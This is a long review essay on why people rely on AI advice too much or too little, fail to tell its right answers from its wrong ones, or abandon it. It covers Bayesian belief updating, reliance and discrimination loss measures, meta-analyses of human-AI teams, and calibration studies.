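# Why people misjudge when to rely on AI: gaps in reliance and discrimination, abandonment, and their cognitive explanations

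## What are the three patterns, and how would an ideal user behave?

Relying on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's output, or letting it stand, instead of acting on one's own judgement. Researchers studied reliance on automated systems in aviation, driving and medicine before they turned to language models. Usually the AI makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision, in the hope that the two together will do better than either alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the two together often do worse than the AI would have done by itself.

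Studies of people working with AI report three recurring failures. People follow the AI too often or too seldom, they cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and they stop using it after it errs. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, propose that three habits of thought explain these failures: changing one's mind too little, applying a judgment of the AI on one task to other tasks, and holding on to early impressions. Evaluating that proposal requires knowing how researchers observe reliance and what a person who made no mistakes would do.

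### The advice experiment

Most of the evidence comes from variants of a single experiment. A person faces a question whose answer the researchers know, sees or can request an AI's recommendation, and then decides. In many versions, the person then learns the correct answer (outcome feedback). Psychologists call this setup a judge-advisor system, with the human as judge and the AI as advisor.

*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes a very simple experiment. 80 online workers saw images made of orange and blue pixels in a ratio of 51 to 49 and had to say which colour was in the majority. An automated assistant recommended an answer, the worker agreed or disagreed, and then the correct answer appeared.

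Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed data from a longer version. Students sorted ships on a map into six classes by a set of rules and rated their confidence. Then they saw the automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the right class. On the same screen, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought the automation was to get the next ship right. Each student did this 120 or 160 times, so the data show how their estimates changed after each success or failure.

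A person who would have given the AI's answer anyway is not relying on it, and researchers can detect this only if the person answers before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, people answered first and could then revise, and in 4 they saw the advice at once (some papers did both). Results from this kind of experiment call for caution, because 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers and 7 used a simulated AI.

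Biswas and colleagues used a variant in which people can delegate, or let the AI answer in their place. They recruited 240 adults in the United States for three tasks of ten questions each: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or delegate it, then saw the AI's answer beside the correct one and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

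### Trust, belief and reliance

Everyday speech often doesn't separate reliance, which is an act, from trust and belief about accuracy. The usual definition of trust comes from John Lee and Katrina See, and *More Than a Feeling*, a paper on trust in robots, repeats it: the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers mostly measure trust by questionnaire. Belief about accuracy is narrower. It is the probability a person gives to the AI's next answer being right, and Strickland and colleagues treat it as one component of trust.

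Biswas and colleagues measured all three in their experiment. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they trusted the system (trust), estimated the AI's chance of being right from 0 to 100 (belief), and either handed the question to the AI or answered it themselves (reliance).

Trust in an AI and reliance on it can differ. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. A person may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. Another may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, which is no evidence that it is right. So higher trust scores on a questionnaire do not show that people rely on the AI more, let alone that they rely on it at the right moments.

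### What the three patterns are

The reliance gap is the difference between how much people rely on an AI and how much they should, given its accuracy and their own. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who relied too much on a language model and filed a court brief containing six cases it had invented. A shopkeeper who keeps overruling stock forecasts that are better than his own relies too little. On a single answer, following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

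The discrimination gap is a shortfall in people's ability to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. ("Discrimination" here does not refer to unfair treatment of groups.) Suppose a student asks a chatbot for twenty historical dates and knows that it gets about one in ten wrong. All twenty arrive in the same fluent tone, and she doubts the two wrong ones no more than the rest. She is right about the chatbot's overall accuracy, but that does not help her find the errors. The term comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In that study, people read a language model's explanation of its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers compared these ratings with the probability the model assigned to the answer. They defined the gap as how much worse people's ratings separate right answers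 from wrong ones than the model's own confidence does.

A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether its answer is right, so even a user with full access to it would miss some errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published values of the AUC for models' confidence on realistic factual questions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

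Abandonment means that someone stops using an AI, as distinct from rejecting one answer or never starting to use it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the standard illustration. A driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late thinks little of it. If her satellite navigation made the same mistake, she might well be reluctant to use it again.

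The reliance gap and the discrimination gap are easy to confuse, so an invented example may help. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so that exactly one of them is right each time, and the AI is right on 70. If nothing about the questions shows which 70, the best policy is to follow the AI every time and get 70 right. Someone who follows it in 70 cases picked at random gets only 58 right on average: 49 by following right advice and 9 by rejecting wrong advice. The other 42 are errors, split evenly between accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Someone who follows the AI in exactly the 70 cases where it is right relies on it just as often but gets all 100 right.

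Guo and colleagues built their framework around this separation. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They split the loss in performance into a part due to the wrong level of reliance and a part due to relying on the wrong occasions. They criticize earlier work for counting accepted errors, which mixes the two. In the example above, a researcher who counted the 21 accepted errors would conclude that the person relied too much, even though the person would have done better by relying more.

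### Where the three explanations come from

Biswas and colleagues link the three patterns to their causes in only one sentence, in a passage of their discussion section about people's general disposition to trust. They write that showing when users under-react, overgeneralise or anchor on early impressions will "expose the cognitive mechanisms behind" reliance gaps, discrimination gaps and abandonment. Under-reaction means changing a belief in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. Overgeneralisation means drawing conclusions about an AI's performance on one task, or about other AIs, from irrelevant evidence. Anchoring means staying too close to a starting value. Their sentence does not match causes to patterns, so anchoring, for example, could be meant to explain abandonment, the discrimination gap or all three patterns.

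Biswas and colleagues do not define the patterns either. They describe the reliance gap twice in passing, once as people giving visible failures more weight than successes and once as people overgeneralising from conspicuous errors. Both descriptions already include a cause, so saying that overgeneralisation explains the gap adds less information. Biswas and colleagues do not define the discrimination gap or abandonment at all, and they do not cite Steyvers and colleagues. The definitions above therefore come from other people's work, and Biswas and colleagues might have defined the patterns differently.

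The researchers measured beliefs, self-confidence, trust ratings and delegation. Their findings concern beliefs, which moved about half as far as probability theory prescribes and partly carried over from one task to the next. Measuring discrimination requires a judgement about each particular answer, but participants gave their probability for the next answer before they had seen it. To show abandonment, participants would have had to decide to give the AI up, whereas they chose afresh on each question. The experiment came closest to measuring the reliance gap, since the researchers knew the AI's accuracy and recorded every delegation. But they used beliefs and confidence to predict delegation, and did not compare it with the amount of delegation that would have produced the most correct answers. The attribution is therefore a reasonable proposal to test rather than a result of the experiment.

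### The ideal user

An ideal user can still turn out to be wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, illustrate this with a weather forecast. If rain is likely enough, taking an umbrella is the correct decision even if the day stays dry. Similarly, a person who follows an AI with a good record and gets a wrong answer may simply have been unlucky, unless something about that answer should have warned them.

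Hullman and colleagues conclude from this that researchers may call participants biased only if they gave them enough information for a perfect reasoner to work out the best decision. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flaws in human judgement, 10 met this condition. Much of the literature is therefore weaker evidence of human error than its conclusions suggest.

The perfect reasoner updates beliefs about accuracy using Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for revising a belief given new evidence. The prior is the belief before the evidence, and the posterior is the belief after it. A prior also has a strength, which can be thought of as the number of past answers it is equivalent to. Someone who believes with a strength of 4 that an AI is right 75% of the time is like someone who has seen it answer four questions and get three right.

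Call the starting belief *m* and its strength *n*, and write the outcome as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After the first answer the new belief is

*m* + (outcome − *m*) / (*n* + 1)

With *m* = 0.75 and *n* = 4, a failure changes the belief by (0 − 0.75)/5 = −0.15, to 0.60, and a success changes it by (1 − 0.75)/5 = +0.05, to 0.80. Counting gives the same result, since three right out of four becomes three out of five after a failure and four out of five after a success.

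The failure counts three times as much as the success, and this is not a bias. Someone who expects success three times in four learns little from a success, so it raises their estimate only slightly, while a failure lowers it more. Because failures are rarer, these changes balance out over many answers if the original estimate was correct.

For later answers the rule is the same, except that the strength grows by one each time, so the steps shrink. The order of the outcomes makes no difference to where the belief ends up, though it makes a good deal of difference on the way:

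| Answers seen | Belief, if the failure comes first | Belief, if the failure comes last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

How far one failure should lower a belief depends on the belief's strength as well as its level. If the same 75% rested on 40 past answers, one failure would lower it only to 0.73. So a researcher who sees a belief fall by fifteen points after one error cannot tell whether that is too much without knowing how firmly the person held it. Biswas and colleagues therefore asked each participant in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Under the rule above, the difference between those two numbers is 1/(*n* + 1), so a person who says 0.80 and 0.60 has a strength of 4. If that person then sees a failure and moves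 only from 0.75 to 0.675, they have under-reacted, because their belief fell half as far as their own answers imply it should.

The rule assumes that the AI's accuracy on the task stays the same. A user who suspects that it changes has good reason to give recent answers more weight. In most of the ship-sorting conditions the accuracy changed, in one case from 90% to 30%, and nobody warned the students when it happened.

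If a right answer is worth the same whoever gives it, and asking the AI takes no time, effort or money, the ideal user delegates whenever they believe the AI is more likely to be right than they are. Someone with a 65% chance of answering correctly alone should delegate if they believe the AI has a 75% chance of being right, but stop if one failure lowers that estimate to 60%. A moderate change in belief can therefore rationally reverse their behaviour. When the AI's answer is already on the screen, the ideal user also judges how likely that particular answer is to be right, which requires discrimination as well as a good estimate of the AI's average accuracy.

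### Slow learning and strong reactions

In the last example, someone who under-reacts to the failure would still have a belief of 0.675, above 0.65, and would keep delegating after the ideal user has stopped. Under-reaction to failure alone therefore predicts that people stay too long with an AI that disappoints them, whereas abandonment looks like the opposite.

Biswas and colleagues found that people updated at about half the Bayesian rate, yet in the same paper's survey of earlier work they write that a few visible errors can depress trust by more than Bayesian updating would suggest. For this they cite Dietvorst and colleagues, who report that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. That finding compares reactions to two forecasters rather than measuring either against a Bayesian benchmark, so it leaves open whether people react too strongly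 to the algorithm or too weakly to the human.

The tension appears even within a single set of data. In the ship-sorting experiments, the students' estimates of the automation's accuracy lagged behind the true figure and never fully reached it, yet they also swung strongly with whatever the automation had done last.

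## How much do people lose by relying on AI too much or too little?

Even before today's AI systems, researchers suspected that people give too much weight to a machine's visible errors. In 1997, human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two opposite mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on automation that isn't reliable enough, as when a pilot stops watching the instruments because the autopilot is on. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, as when hospital staff silence an alarm after too many false alerts.

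Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied both over-reliance and under-reliance in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). In three experiments, students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve the trust, so an explanation that corrects under-reliance can also cause over-reliance.

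Biswas and colleagues cite this work when they describe the reliance gap as giving visible failures more weight than successes. Under that narrower definition, the gap can only lead to too little reliance, and a person who accepts every answer from a poor AI would have no gap. People may also lose nothing by weighing evidence this way. Someone who overreacts slightly to a failure loses no right answers if they still think the AI is better than they are and keep following it. To find out how much people lose, researchers have to compare what people did with what would have served them better.

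### Counting errors in both directions

The simplest measures are the over-reliance rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people follow, and the under-reliance rate, which is the share of its right answers that people reject. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that gave people AI advice with or without written explanations. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

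In the same experiment, explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that explanations helped people distinguish them. If an AI is right most of the time, following it more often will raise this kind of score even if people's judgement does not improve.

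The two simple rates can also include mere agreement with the AI. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure in 2023 that avoids this by comparing people's answers before and after they see the advice. Their definition of appropriate reliance, which Raees and Papangelis quote, is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas for its two parts:

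- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person's final answer was right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person's final answer was right.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. Suppose each question has only two possible answers. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Someone who switches at random in 40% of disagreements scores 0.4 on AI reliance and 0.6 on self-reliance, on average. Each pair of scores adds up to 1 because none of the three can tell good advice from bad. A total above 1 shows that a person switches more readily when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

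In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations that included examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only which features had mattered to the AI, by between 0.3% and 32.9%. Their relative self-reliance was lower than that of participants who saw no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the ranges are wide and the comparison groups differ. But their directions are consistent with examples making people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

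Schemmer's two numbers measure how often people made the right choice in each situation, but not how many correct answers they lost through wrong choices. If the AI is very accurate, few cases count towards relative self-reliance, so people with a very low score on it may still lose hardly any correct answers.

### Separating how often from when

Guo and colleagues measure losses in the units of the task itself, such as right answers or money earned. They calculate four scores:

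1. The baseline is the score of the AI alone or of the human alone, whichever is better.
2. The benchmark is the score of a perfect reasoner who sees each case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, and chooses between the two answers.
3. The constrained benchmark is the best score the perfect reasoner could get if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
4. The last is the score that the real person achieved.

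The reliance loss is the drop from the benchmark to the constrained benchmark, caused by following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the further drop to the person's actual score, caused by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining human and AI could add.

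Suppose that in the earlier example, where the AI gets 70 of 100 disagreements right, the questions now give some clue to whether the AI is right. Sixty are clear cases, such as sharp photographs, and the AI is right on 54. The other 40 are doubtful, such as blurred photographs, and the AI is right on only 16, which leaves the person right on 24.

The ideal user follows the AI in the 60 clear cases and their own judgement in the 40 doubtful ones, and gets 54 + 24 = 78 right. A user who follows the AI only 40 times does best by choosing all 40 from the clear cases. On average, they get 36 of those right. Relying on themselves for the rest, they get 2 of the other 20 clear cases and 24 of the doubtful ones right, for a total of 62. The reliance loss is therefore 78 − 62 = 16. If they instead pick the 40 cases at random, they get 28 right by following the AI and 18 right in the 60 cases where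 they rely on themselves, for a total of 46. The discrimination loss is therefore 62 − 46 = 16.

Following the AI every time gives a baseline score of 70, and combining human and AI could add at most 8 right answers to that. Each loss is 16 right answers, twice the largest possible gain, so the user would have done far better to follow the AI every time.

The same calculation for other numbers of follows shows that the two losses depend on each other:

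| Times the user follows the AI | Best possible score | Score if picked at random | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 48 | 0 |
| 40 | 62 | 46 | 16 | 16 |
| 60 | 78 | 54 | 0 | 24 |
| 80 | 74 | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| 100 | 70 | 70 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose someone persuades the user to follow the AI 60 times, the ideal number, instead of 40. If the user still picks cases at random, the reliance loss disappears but the discrimination loss grows from 16 to 24, so the score rises only from 46 to 54. A user who cannot tell clear cases from doubtful ones does best by following the AI all 100 times. Under Guo and colleagues' definitions, this is over-reliance, because the perfect reasoner follows the AI only 60 times. A person who over-relies in this sense would therefore not always do better by relying on the AI less.

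Even the ideal user, who makes the best possible use of the information they can see, does not get a perfect score on Schemmer's measure. They follow the AI in 54 of the 70 cases where it is right (0.77) and reject it in 24 of the 30 where it is wrong (0.80).

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations didn't help because they made people rely on it too much. People did follow the AI more often than the perfect reasoner would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed.

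The other two experiments had different results. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. The benchmark was barely above the AI's own score, so human judgement could add almost nothing to its accuracy. People who were told the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who were shown a heatmap of the words that influenced it, but a similar reliance loss. In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

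These figures depend on estimates of what a perfect reasoner could have known, which is hard to work out when every case is a different piece of text. Guo and colleagues' main estimates use the outcomes in the experiment itself, which gives the perfect reasoner something close to hindsight and sets an upper limit that no real person could be expected to reach. The researchers came to the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together. The method does not show why people chose the wrong cases for relying on the AI. They may have misjudged the AI's chance of being right or their own.

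### How large the loss is across experiments

Few researchers publish the numbers needed to separate the losses from relying on AI too much from the losses from relying on it too little. Many do report how well people and the AI performed alone and together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 such experiments from 2020 to 2023, with 370 comparisons in total. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

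On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

Results varied widely around the average. When the human alone was better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did much worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two on tasks with a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). They did better on tasks such as writing or drawing (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons, that gain could be due to chance.

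Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, detecting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their changes to the AI's answers introduced about 4 more errors per hundred answers than they corrected. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so their changes corrected about 17 more errors per hundred than they introduced.

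Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but there may be a simpler explanation. If an AI is much better than a person, overriding it may help in very few cases, as Guo and colleagues found with Lai and Tan's hotel reviews. Even a fairly discerning person will then do more harm than good by overriding it. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

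Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. Their latest collection, from October 2026, contains 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second result is based on only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments had not tested the AI alone. The intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the figures do not show that the shortfall has grown.

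AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, as what they call a sanity check. The result therefore deserves less confidence than its size suggests, though it agrees with the earlier analysis, which drew on almost entirely different studies. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular workplace.

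These figures understate the full loss from poor reliance. In the example of 100 disagreements, they would include the gap between the user's 46 right answers and the 70 that the AI gets alone, but not the 8 more that an ideal user could have gained by choosing well. They also do not show whether people relied on the AI too much or too little, since either can make a person and an AI together score lower than the better of the two alone.

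### Preferring a human is a different thing

Many other experiments have tested whether people prefer advice or services from a human or from an AI. Researchers call a preference for the human "aversion" and a preference for the AI "appreciation". Two meta-analyses from 2025 summarise this work using Cohen's *d*, which, like Hedges' *g*, expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 effects from 76,142 people and finds a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). The aversion has shrunk over time, to near zero in the most recent years, and was smaller in more realistic studies. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which covers 442 effects from 163 studies, people preferred the AI (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred the human (*d* = −0.50).

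Aversion to AI and under-reliance on it are measured against different standards, so aversion doesn't prove that people rely on AI too little. Studies of preference compare how people respond to an AI with how they respond to a human, while studies of under-reliance compare what people did with what would have given the best result. A patient who prefers a doctor who is right 90% of the time to an AI that is right 75% of the time shows aversion but is making a sensible choice. If no doctor is available, the same patient may still accept the AI's answer too readily.

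One of the two conditions in the second meta-analysis is whether people think the AI is more capable. When they are right that it is less capable, preferring a human does not reduce their accuracy. In the first meta-analysis, only 165 of the 440 comparisons can be classified by whether the AI was better than, equal to or worse than the human. For the rest, we cannot tell whether the preference was a mistake. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, points out that we can judge whether people rely on an AI well or badly only by comparing their use of it with evidence of how well it performs. He adds that some people reject AI on principle, for example because they think a decision about a person should respect that person's dignity. It would be wrong to count such a refusal as an error of judgement.

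People's attitudes toward AI also don't fully predict how they use it. Only 67 of the 440 effects in the first meta-analysis measure behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI with how often they took its advice. People who reported relying on it more tended to follow its advice more often, but the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

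### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Most experiments force people to choose an answer, but outside the laboratory people can often decline to give one, and sometimes they should. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice affects how often people decline to answer. Participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that the model would get wrong, and it was wrong almost every time.

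In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. A repeat of the experiment found rates of 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people declined 35% of the time without it and 1% with it. The extra answers were mostly wrong. When no money was at stake, people answered correctly 27.5% of the time without the AI and 9.2% with it, across the experiments that measured accuracy. Some people with the AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 100.

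In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer by writing "I don't know". In the first of these experiments, people with the AI were right 17% of the time and declined 2% of the time, compared with 33% and 21% for people without it. If those percentages refer to all six questions, people with the AI lost about 38 cents on average and people without it lost about 8 cents, while declining all six would have meant losing nothing.

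Under these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they have more than a 50% chance of being right. People with the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so most of them acted sensibly given what they believed, but the belief was mistaken. It is unclear whether it was also unreasonable. Participants had no record of this AI's performance on such questions, and the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. Someone used to a chatbot that usually answers factual questions correctly had little reason to expect this. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, the experiment therefore shows a large loss without proving that people reasoned badly.

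The result also depends on the AI being wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues gave the questions to three stronger models, including GPT-5.5. All three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. With advice from one of those models, people who stopped saying "I don't know" might have answered more questions correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying it to the same extent when the advice is usually good.

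### Whether checking is worth the effort

So far we have treated accepting a wrong answer from the AI as a loss. But checking takes time and effort, and a person may reasonably decide that the benefit isn't worth it. On this account, some of what looks like over-reliance is a reasonable choice rather than an error in how people think about the AI.

Suppose a right answer is worth *v*, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the AI is right with probability *p*. Checking costs *c* and always reveals the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth *pv* on average, and checking is worth *v* − *c*. So checking pays only if

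*c* < (1 − *p*)*v*

If a right answer is worth £10 and the AI is right 90% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than £1. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the limit falls to 20p. A sensible user of a very accurate AI may therefore check nothing and follow all its wrong answers, giving an over-reliance rate of 100%. If a wrong answer also does damage worth *d*, the limit rises to (1 − *p*)(*v* + *d*), where *p* is the probability that the AI is right and *v* is the value of a right answer. Because of this added damage, the lawyers who filed invented cases in court should have checked them, even if their chatbot was usually right.

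The account predicts that people will rely less on unchecked advice when accuracy is worth more to them, and Marcoccia and colleagues' payments had this effect. When consulting the AI was optional, people with money at stake consulted it less often, 4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in one experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in another. Payment also raised accuracy with the AI available in all three experiments, for example from 7% to 14% when the advice appeared automatically. The advice was no better, so people must have overridden it more often. Some of the reliance without payment therefore depended on how hard people were willing to try.

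Most of the loss remained, though. Even with money at stake, people with the AI were right only 14% to 17% of the time, compared with 27% to 33% for people without it. Larger payments might have closed more of the gap, since the most anyone could win was 60 cents. But saving effort cannot easily explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", because leaving a question blank takes less effort than asking an AI, reading its reply and typing an answer. The effort of checking also doesn't explain why people were so confident in the first place. It only explains why someone who is already fairly sure of an answer doesn't check it.

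A smaller study gives the effort account some further support. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people edited an AI's replies to employees' questions, checking them against a reference document. Some tasks included features meant to make people think before accepting the AI's text. People who had one of these features, called Formulate, used more of the AI's text when the feature was absent, and the researchers suggest they were making up for their earlier effort. People also sometimes added the AI's text to an answer that was already correct, even when the two contradicted each other. Both findings fit the idea that people avoid work, but this explanation is the researchers' interpretation of how people behaved. A more direct test would vary how hard the AI's answers are to check while keeping the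 rewards and the AI's accuracy the same, which neither this study nor the film experiments did.

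## How well can people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones?

A person can know an AI's average accuracy and still be unable to find its errors, like the student with the historical dates. Researchers measure how well people find errors by asking them how likely each answer is to be right, then scoring their ratings for calibration and discrimination.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated person rates at 70 are right. Discrimination means giving higher ratings to right answers than to wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives an extreme example of calibration without discrimination. A system that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors.

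The AUC measures discrimination as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which a person rates the right answer higher. Suppose a person rates an AI's two right answers 80 and 60, and its two wrong answers 70 and 50. The right answer is rated higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 60 and 70, so the AUC is 0.75. A tie usually counts as half a pair, so a person who gives every answer the same rating scores 0.5.

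The average rating in this example is 65, but only half the answers are right, so the ratings are 15 points too high. If the person lowered each rating by 15, the average would match the AI's accuracy, but the AUC would still be 0.75 because the order would not change. A warning that an AI is less accurate than people think can therefore correct their overall estimate without helping them tell which answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues made the same distinction for behaviour, between losses from following the AI too often or too seldom and losses from following it on the wrong occasions.

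### What people can tell from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured the discrimination gap with three language models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions in a few words. Each model also wrote an explanation of its answer. In the first experiment, 122 people read these explanations and each rated 40 answers, without seeing the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, that confidence was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

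| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were also poorly calibrated: with GPT-3.5, their ratings missed the true rate of correct answers by about 29 points on average, mostly because they were too high. The choice of questions partly explains the poor calibration. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and participants could not have known that the questions were so hard for the models.

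Participants could not make up for the missing information with their own knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave a final answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated themselves as more expert in a topic were not measurably better at spotting the model's errors in it.

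A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the certainty and length of the explanations. Each began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some were short, and some gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty. People's ratings closely followed the certainty expressed. Ratings also rose with length, although length did not indicate whether the answer was right. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the answer and phrase alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

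In that experiment, every question appeared with every kind of wording, so the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where they agreed, such as those for "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. This suggests that much of the gap arises because ordinary explanations leave out the model's uncertainty. But this was a simulation, and no participant used an AI whose wording always matched its confidence. With practice, people might come to rely on such wording more, or stop noticing it.

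Matched wording did not lead participants to more correct answers, either. They were better at suspecting the model's errors but didn't know the right answers. Discrimination is useful only to someone who can act on a suspicion, such as by looking up the answer, asking someone else or leaving the question blank.

OpenAI and Google released these three models between 2022 and 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but people may or may not be able to spot the ones that remain. Later experiments with newer models give some evidence on this, though they measure what people do with an answer rather than how they rate it.

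### Good advisers and good answers

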